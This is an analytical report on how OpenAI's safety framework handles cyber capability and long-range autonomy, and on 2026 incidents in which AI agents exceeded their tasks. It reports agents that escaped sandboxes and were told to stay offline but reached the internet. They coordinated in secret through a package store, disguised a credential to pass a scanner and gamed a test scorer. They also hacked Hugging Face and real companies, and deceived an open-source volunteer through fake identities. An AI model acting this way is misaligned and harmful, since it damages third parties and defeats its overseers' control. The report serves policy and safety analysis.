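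| High cyber capability? | Long-range autonomy? | Safeguards needed on the unconditional reading? | Safeguards needed on the conditional reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Unknown | Yes | Depends on what OpenAI assumes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The conditional reading fits the purpose of the rule. OpenAI calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and only one danger in the row comes from a model inside the company, the one that involves long-range autonomy. A model that loses track of its plan after an hour probably can't dismantle the company's monitoring, so safeguards against its doing so would achieve very little.

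The wording favours the unconditional reading, though. OpenAI limited the safeguard to large-scale internal deployment, and could have limited it to autonomous models too. Instead, it listed lack of autonomy among the claims it can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI must make a safety case for every model at High in cybersecurity, and can do so by showing that the model lacks autonomy. On the conditional reading, a model without autonomy would never need a safety case, so the claim would be useless at the only High threshold that calls for misalignment safeguards. This argument isn't decisive, because OpenAI describes its list of claims and safeguards as illustrative.

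A second table, on research categories, doesn't settle the matter either. It lists OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy, which is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High or Critical capability in any tracked category. Read alone, that requirement covers every such model, including the many that OpenAI already treated as High in biology. But because OpenAI lists it as a potential response to long-range autonomy, it may apply only once a model has that ability.

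In practice, the two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. On the unconditional reading, OpenAI has to show that a model can't act autonomously before relying on that fact, while on the conditional reading, it can delay the safeguards until someone shows that the model can.

### What OpenAI knew about the model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 5 February, describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI used three kinds of test, involving professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed the preset mark on each. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its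 predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability but could not rule it out, and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Sam Altman was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI was much less cautious about long-range autonomy. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model was autonomous enough to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. In the same passage, it admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench. In a note at the end, OpenAI said it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and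 promised to make this clearer in future versions.

OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but the monitor reviewed the agent's actions afterwards and so couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI also admitted that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, so it couldn't easily argue that it had met the requirement anyway. The monitoring did provide some evidence that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, but OpenAI didn't present this as a full safety case.

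The best evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy came from Irregular, a security company that tests models. Its CyScenarioBench tests whether an agent can carry out attacks with several stages, which require it to plan, choose between branches, stay within constraints, and recover when the system isn't in the state it expected. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it. This makes it a poor candidate for a long attack without human direction.

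Some of the other results suggest more autonomy. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. It was still producing new findings after processing 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so that a session can continue, allowed it to work this long. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the agent had to control a computer over unreliable connections, probing and waiting to find out which worked. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. In another, security alerts stopped the agent until it found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI concluded from the network scenarios as a whole that the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy".

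CAISI's finding and Irregular's are compatible. CAISI's experts used the model to look for bugs, which an agent can do for days without carrying one plan through to the end. CyScenarioBench is closer to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy because the agent has to complete a whole operation. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of zero on CyScenarioBench is therefore the more relevant result, but there is some reason to doubt it. GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model, had solved one challenge. Irregular also ran the two models in different agent software, and on its simple network attacks GPT-5.2 succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 86%. The difference in software may have lowered the newer model's scores.

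A deeper problem with OpenAI's position is that one of its criteria for High in cybersecurity largely overlaps with its description of long-range autonomy. A model meets the criterion if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack carried out without human direction. A model could meet the criterion and still lack long-range autonomy if, for instance, it could break into one company but couldn't sustain a campaign large enough to cause severe harm, or couldn't trick employees when the plan required it. But OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such operations, so it had little basis for confidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

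Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a related warning. It told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor, and measured how well it did. Taking the best of ten attempts at each task, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. The tasks were short and took place in a sandbox, and nobody was trying to catch the model, so the results provide little direct evidence about long-range autonomy. But Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI gave for omitting the safeguards.

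### The complaint under Californian law

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires major AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said that OpenAI had reached High in cybersecurity and released the model, apparently without the misalignment safeguards. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the rule was unclear, the group added, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

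OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations. The company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous. In his view, OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. It lets a company write its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it.

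The complaint is most persuasive on timing. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by revising one line of the framework in January. Instead, it announced its interpretation in the same document as the release, so outsiders could not tell whether it was explaining what it had always meant or adjusting the rule to fit the model. OpenAI's reading is natural enough that it may well be sincere. But a published commitment protects the public much less if the company can decide what it means after seeing the test results.

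The complaint about autonomy is harder to judge. A high score on a benchmark of autonomous tasks doesn't show that a model can carry out a severe attack alone, and the Midas Project had no better test than OpenAI did. The group was right that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, but whether OpenAI had to prove this depends on which reading of the framework is correct.

A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. In February, the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, Nolan reported. No official ruling on the complaint seems to have become public since.

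### The same conclusion about stronger models

OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its next models, although the evidence was changing. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) repeats that the company did not yet have evidence of the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy that self-exfiltration or sabotage would require. It bases this on results from proxies such as TerminalBench and on the "limited coherence and goal sustenance" that OpenAI saw when it monitored internal use of models with similar capabilities.

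The observation of limited coherence is a useful addition because it comes from real work and concerns what matters most here, whether an agent can hold on to a goal. But the model OpenAI names is GPT-5.3-Codex, so the company was judging GPT-5.4 Thinking partly by the older model's behaviour. The two performed differently on CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of the 11 challenges, which Irregular interpreted as a higher ability to operate over long scenarios. However, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's simulated networks.

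OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed on 23 April, with much the same wording and the same two grounds. By then there was considerably more evidence on the other side:

| | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (March) | GPT-5.5 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | None | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| OpenAI's simulated networks completed | 80% | 73% | 93% |
| UK institute's 32-step network attack | Not completed | Not completed | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts |
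| OpenAI's finding on long-range autonomy | No evidence yet | No evidence yet | No evidence at present |

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that its 32-step attack would take an expert 20 hours. It thought GPT-5.5's one success might mean the model could autonomously attack small company networks from start to finish, if the attacker already had access and security was weak. In OpenAI's tests on widely used software, GPT-5.5 kept up vulnerability research for several days and found credible flaws in well-defended programs.

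These results also show the limits of the model's autonomy. The institute's network had no active defenders, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate test on an industrial control system. People supervised and redirected the multi-day research campaigns, and the model didn't produce a complete working attack in any of them, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort.

OpenAI may therefore have been right about GPT-5.5, especially because it was asking a narrower question than its framework's definition suggests. The definition covers any sequence of actions sufficient for a High threat model. In the system cards, OpenAI asks whether the model could steal its own weights or sabotage research inside OpenAI, where the defences are presumably much better than on a small company's network. That is a sensible question about internal safeguards, but OpenAI had not said in advance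 what result would change its answer, so readers can't tell how close GPT-5.5 came to that result.

Scores on the proxy were also nearing the maximum. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI again treated as High in cybersecurity, scored 92% on a version of TerminalBench. A test with so few failures left can't distinguish well between a competent assistant and an agent that could run a long attack, and OpenAI had not said what score would count as long-range autonomy. Outside measurements couldn't settle whether Sol had it, because METR (2026) produced three widely differing estimates of the model's time horizon and considered none of them robust.

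In July, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston renewed his charge. He argued that OpenAI had justified leaving out the safeguards in February by saying that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI didn't answer questions about whether the models had reached its Critical threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

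The attack greatly weakens the case for treating the models that carried it out as lacking long-range autonomy. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had that autonomy five months before. The attacking models got past OpenAI's sandboxes, which is the danger the cybersecurity row describes, although OpenAI could object that the break-in fell far short of the deaths or economic damage that define severe harm. Even on the conditional reading, the misalignment safeguards should probably have applied to these models' large-scale use inside the company before the attack.

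The clause mattered much less for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI found that the model had Critical capability, which already required safeguards during development. The clause still matters for models that reach High but not Critical, until OpenAI publishes the promised new version of the framework.

### What to assume when nobody has measured the condition

OpenAI's reading of the rule would cause little trouble if the company had a good test for long-range autonomy. Without one, it works as follows:

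1. OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.
2. OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy, so no test result can establish that a model has it.
3. Until something establishes it, OpenAI treats the model as lacking it.
4. So no test result can bring the safeguards into force.

Experts could judge whether a model is autonomous enough to require the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex and could have decided that the model was. But no result required that decision, and a company with a model ready to release has reasons to prefer the opposite one. Without such a judgement, the most convincing proof of long-range autonomy is an incident, which the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

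This default also discourages OpenAI from building a better test of autonomy, because as long as an unmeasured ability counts as absent, a better test can only add to the company's obligations. If the ability were presumed present, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to build one, since it could let the company remove unneeded safeguards from harmless models. OpenAI may still build a better test, as it has committed to research on measuring autonomy and said in February that it was accelerating that work.

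How much a finding of "no evidence" should reduce concern depends on how likely the available tests are to detect the ability. Suppose experts initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and the test never gives a false alarm. A negative result lowers that chance to about 9% if the test detects autonomy 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if it detects autonomy 20% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published any estimate of how often TerminalBench would reveal a model with long-range autonomy, so it's impossible to say which case is closer to the truth.

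OpenAI required additional cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity. For autonomy, it relied instead on having no definitive evidence of the ability. By that standard, it could have said it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability and released the model without the additional safeguards. If it had applied the cyber standard to autonomy, it would have had to ask whether its proxies, which it had already called less than robust, ruled the ability out.

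Treating the two differently can reasonably be defended. OpenAI had three tests that any model with High cyber capability should pass, so it could rule out models that failed one and didn't presume every model dangerous until proven otherwise. It could no longer rule out High capability when GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. Autonomy had no such tests, and a company that required safeguards for every ability it couldn't measure might have to restrict even very weak models.

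But this is an argument for finding a test that can rule autonomy out, which is much easier than measuring it precisely. CyScenarioBench could have served as a rough one. If OpenAI had decided in January that a model lacked long-range autonomy if it solved none of the challenges, and might have it otherwise, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been exempt on the conditional reading. The safeguards would have become mandatory with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. Such a rule would probably have required safeguards for some models too early, but OpenAI's staff and the public would have known beforehand what result would matter.

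The right default depends more on what the safeguards cost and what they prevent than on whether a good test exists. To use invented numbers, suppose that safeguards for internal use cost $50 million, and would prevent an average of $1 billion in damage if the model had long-range autonomy and none if it didn't. They would be worth having whenever the chance of autonomy exceeded 5%, so a company that was 90% sure its model lacked autonomy should still pay for them. If they cost $900 million because they slowed down all of the company's research, it would make sense to wait for strong evidence of autonomy.

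OpenAI's later experience suggests that such safeguards are at least practical. When it redeployed a long-running model inside the company, OpenAI added a monitor that could interrupt a session. Users could then inspect the model's actions and resume the work if the alarm was false. Testing the monitor required examples of bad behaviour but no score for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

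## What autonomous agents did in the incidents of 2026

Between 20 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed cases in which agents had exceeded the limits of their tasks. Nobody had asked any of these agents to harm a real person or company. People who want autonomy tracked can therefore argue that tracking a list of specific harms missed the danger. Opponents can reply that the agents did most of the damage by hacking, which developers already test for.

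### Acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. A few employees were using it under monitoring. In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible under the rules of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up on this part of the job. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the new method and used it to set a series of records.

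In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

Many controls on agents check one action at a time, so they can miss harm that results from several actions together. Suppose a company lets an agent read its customer list, turn text into images, and upload images to a public website. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent that uses all three in a row can publish every customer's address. Tightening the rule for any one step would block a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole session and looks for where the actions are leading. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering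 instructions as a run went on, so an agent can break a rule on the second day just because it has lost track of the rule.

A list of severe harms wouldn't have caught any of this, since publishing a training trick isn't a step towards mass death or economic ruin. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests missed it too. Of all the incidents, this is the clearest example of problems caused by long unsupervised work, but it is also among the least harmful.

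### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the lead-up to the July attack on Hugging Face began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another, using a shared store of software packages as a message board. Some had reached the internet by 26 May, although OpenAI had meant to keep them offline. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and saw agents passing messages through the store, but the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped. After the agents' activity knocked out the store on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the credentials they had been using, and resumed testing. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed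 several such signals and failed to act on them.

In ExploitGym, the test in question, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198.

The best account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved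 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks, but a public paper about ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

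On either account, the goal was a good test score. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its review of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents recognised that they were attacking an outside company without permission. One hesitated for this reason, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

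According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and compromised an unspecified amount of credentials and internal data. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

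Hundreds of agents shared the work of this five-day operation. One found exposed passwords and posted them, another used them to get into Hugging Face's servers, and others read files that their peers had already taken. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This makes autonomy harder to track by testing single agents, since a model with a modest time horizon might manage a much longer operation as a group. OpenAI's new monitor could also miss a harmful plan if it reads one session at a time, because each session might contain only a small part of the plan.

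METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove confidential information. The investigators couldn't run the internal model. They also had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that Sol's analyses often reflected the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and in one case described a plainly deceptive action in misleadingly mild terms. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from records that METR could cross-check, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

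### Real targets in other companies' tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these tests, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had a working connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

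The three organisations were victims of three different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It broke into the real company in four separate runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then took and used. The model had considered early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but talked itself into believing it was still in a simulation.
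- An internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). This is fair for the early part of each attack, since a model that believes everything around it is fictional has little reason to hold back. It's less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had stopped believing this. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

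AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are far from independent.

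One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the volunteer who ran the project to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but thought that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

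The last row of this table uses the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so that all four cases have the same yardstick:

| | OpenAI's long-horizon model | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task given | Improve a training method; solve a set problem | Attack a test program through a specified flaw | Find hidden data on a fictional network | Solve a hacking challenge |
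| Did anyone intend harm? | No | No | No, only to a simulated target | No, only to a simulated target |
| Was hacking the means? | In part | Yes, including unknown flaws | Yes, mostly basic techniques | Yes, combined with deceiving people |
| Length of the activity | An hour to get out of the sandbox | About five days, across many agents | Not published | Up to about three days |
| Actual damage | Results published against instructions | 41 servers entered; credentials, code and some data taken | Credentials and data exposed; malicious code on 15 systems | No real-world harm found |
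| Existing category | Undermining safeguards (research only) | Cybersecurity (tracked) | Cybersecurity (tracked) | Cybersecurity (tracked) for the code; none for the deception |

### The argument over the Critical threshold

OpenAI said on 21 July that its safety bodies would review the Hugging Face case under the Preparedness Framework. Within days, outsiders were arguing that the models had already reached Critical in cybersecurity. Calvin, of Encode, told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this attack fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works. Johnston, of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he also pointed out a difficulty in the wording. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown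 flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That might require an attack on the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. The evidence available in July didn't show such an attack.

The evidence for this route to Critical is mixed. The agents had no human help, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three previously unknown flaws that they used. But they broke into only a few organisations' systems, and they began the attack on Hugging Face with passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. On Johnston's point about the kernel, OpenAI later reported that agents had attacked a kernel inside the company's own research systems on 19 July. They adapted a published method for a known flaw, so this wouldn't count as exploiting an unknown one.

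The other route fits better. It requires a model to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. These agents had even less direction, since nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and called it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. A defender of a High rating could still reply that human intruders already use most of these methods, and that the use of AI agents doesn't necessarily make this a new kind of attack.

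What hundreds of agents do together should probably count as evidence of what one model can do, because OpenAI's tests are supposed to give a model the best supporting software available, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies.

OpenAI didn't rate the internal model in its August summary of the incident. The Critical finding it later announced was about Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that a different unreleased model was behind the breach. A rating would have changed little for the internal model after 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of it. It would matter more for judging the weeks before the attack, because if the model already had Critical capability in June, the framework required OpenAI to have Critical safeguards in place during development.

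### How far the evidence goes

All of the serious incidents happened during tests in which the developers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. The internal model at OpenAI had no system prompt telling it to stay within bounds, and some agents were allowed to do far more reasoning than any product permits. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In its preliminary experiments, adding its production software and instructions could cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. Although these results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, they are a good reason not to apply AISI's 8% figure to ordinary use.

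Faults in the tests also pushed the agents towards misbehaviour. Many ExploitGym tasks had no solution, Anthropic's models had false information about the internet, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that nobody could solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks and wrong instructions, so even a model that breaks the rules only when a task is faulty could do so fairly often outside a laboratory.

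These conditions matter less for judging what the models can do. A criminal who stole a model or removed its refusals would also be using it without safeguards, so the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence of ability. It is much weaker evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar. METR's brief excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, although METR had earlier listed this among the questions an investigation of such an incident should answer, as The Decoder reported.

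The public also knows mainly about incidents that developers chose to disclose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. There may well be similar cases that neither the developer nor the victim has found.

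### Was autonomy the missing item?

One argument for treating autonomy as a risk of its own is that the incidents involved no malicious user. The people involved were testers with an ordinary objective, so there was no deliberate misuse for safeguards to stop. AISI concluded from the incidents that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from deliberate misuse. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for loss of control, which isn't a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework.

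Evidence also suggests that the length of unsupervised work mattered in itself. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning. Because OpenAI set the reasoning budgets, the extra time probably helped cause the behaviour. A cybersecurity score wouldn't capture this effect, since the same model with the same hacking skill was safer when it had less time.

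AISI's case shows a different gap. The agent relied on lies to a volunteer as much as on malicious code. OpenAI's framework no longer includes persuasion, so it now covers such lies mainly through its definition of long-range autonomy.

However, the agents did nearly all of the damage by hacking, a risk developers had already considered. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had led it to expect that models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though it treats the model's choice to do so as a separate and important matter. An equally persistent agent with no hacking skill would probably not have escaped its sandbox in the five days. The damage also fell far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm.

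The last point is weaker for Anthropic's incidents, where weak passwords and an open internet connection were enough. An agent would need access, time and persistence to do what Claude did there, but not High cyber capability. Of these, only cyber capability has a threshold. The small damage is also a poor guide to the danger in these cases, because the agents were trying to get a test score. An agent trying to destroy Hugging Face's servers could have done far more harm with the same access.

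OpenAI already had the right risk category and safeguards that would have helped, so neither side's account fully explains what went wrong there. The company was monitoring the reasoning of agents in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If OpenAI had tracked autonomy as a separate risk but applied its safeguards at the same points, the result would probably not have changed.

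Considering autonomy could have made a difference earlier, when OpenAI was deciding how securely to contain its models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well the models could hack, so it had to make that decision before it had the result. But it already knew that it had trained the internal model for persistence, that it was giving some agents very large budgets, and that they had access to a shared service. These facts were enough to justify stronger containment without a finished threat model. They were also available on 27 June, when the staff on call let the test continue.

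## How other developers and laws classify autonomy

Microsoft's safety framework requires stronger security and a further review for a model that can do several days' work unaided, even if it cannot hack or help make a weapon. This comes close to treating autonomy as a risk of its own. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also started with thresholds for autonomy, but have since replaced them with thresholds for sabotage, stealth and AI research. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly treated autonomy as one way people could lose control of a model.

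### A threshold measured in working days

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's document for regulators but is a separate policy. One of its five tracked capabilities is "advanced autonomy", which Microsoft defines as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development. There are four levels:

- Low: the model completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour.
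- Medium: it completes software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, but a person has to step in when complex errors arise or the environment changes.
- High: it completes a range of general tasks worth several days of labour and recovers from complex errors itself. Alternatively, it does the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts.
- Critical: it fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

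Microsoft defines these levels by the work a model can do rather than the harm it could cause. It prepares risk scenarios for every capability it tracks, but a model can reach High on autonomy without anyone showing that it could carry out one of them. Microsoft says only that each tracked capability could threaten national security or public safety at scale, and doesn't explain how autonomy would do so.

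METR's time horizons give a rough idea of where real models would fall on Microsoft's scale. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate suggests Medium, while Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours", or two working days, might count as High. But Microsoft doesn't specify a success rate, and at 80% the horizon for Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, which would put it at Low.

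Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, including some for autonomy, planning and tool use. It does this during and after the main phase of training, before deployment, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. The screening uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. The version of TerminalBench on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92% would not qualify, so Microsoft would have had to find a harder test, whereas OpenAI kept using its proxy.

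Microsoft must protect a model rated High against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, including by encrypting its weights and restricting access to them. It must also reduce the risk to Low or Medium before deployment, and will pause development and deployment if it can't.

This last duty suits weapons better than autonomy. A model that reliably refuses questions about pathogens gives a novice less help, so its rating can fall. A monitor can stop an agent from doing something harmful, but the agent can still work for days. To lower the agent's rating, Microsoft would have to make the model worse at its job or count the monitor towards the rating. It may be able to count the monitor, since its assessment can take account of safeguards in the surrounding system. Otherwise the rule could stop it from deploying a good and harmless coding agent, which is the problem critics of a general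 autonomy threshold predict.

### Why two developers gave up their autonomy thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but doesn't automatically require them.

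Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. It later concluded that replication, "at the levels we initially considered", didn't call for the stricter safeguards. This is evidence for people who want a pathway first, because Anthropic set a threshold without a mature threat model and then decided it was too low. But the decision concerned only those initial levels, so a more capable replicating model might still need the safeguards.

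The levels were fairly modest by later standards. Anthropic described its autonomy benchmark of the time as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon had reached that range by November 2025.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, because rapid, unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought that a model's skill at AI research might give early warning of automated research in other fields. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

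The AI R&D-4 threshold measured research ability, but Anthropic was mainly concerned that a misaligned model could sabotage the company from inside. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic therefore had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them.

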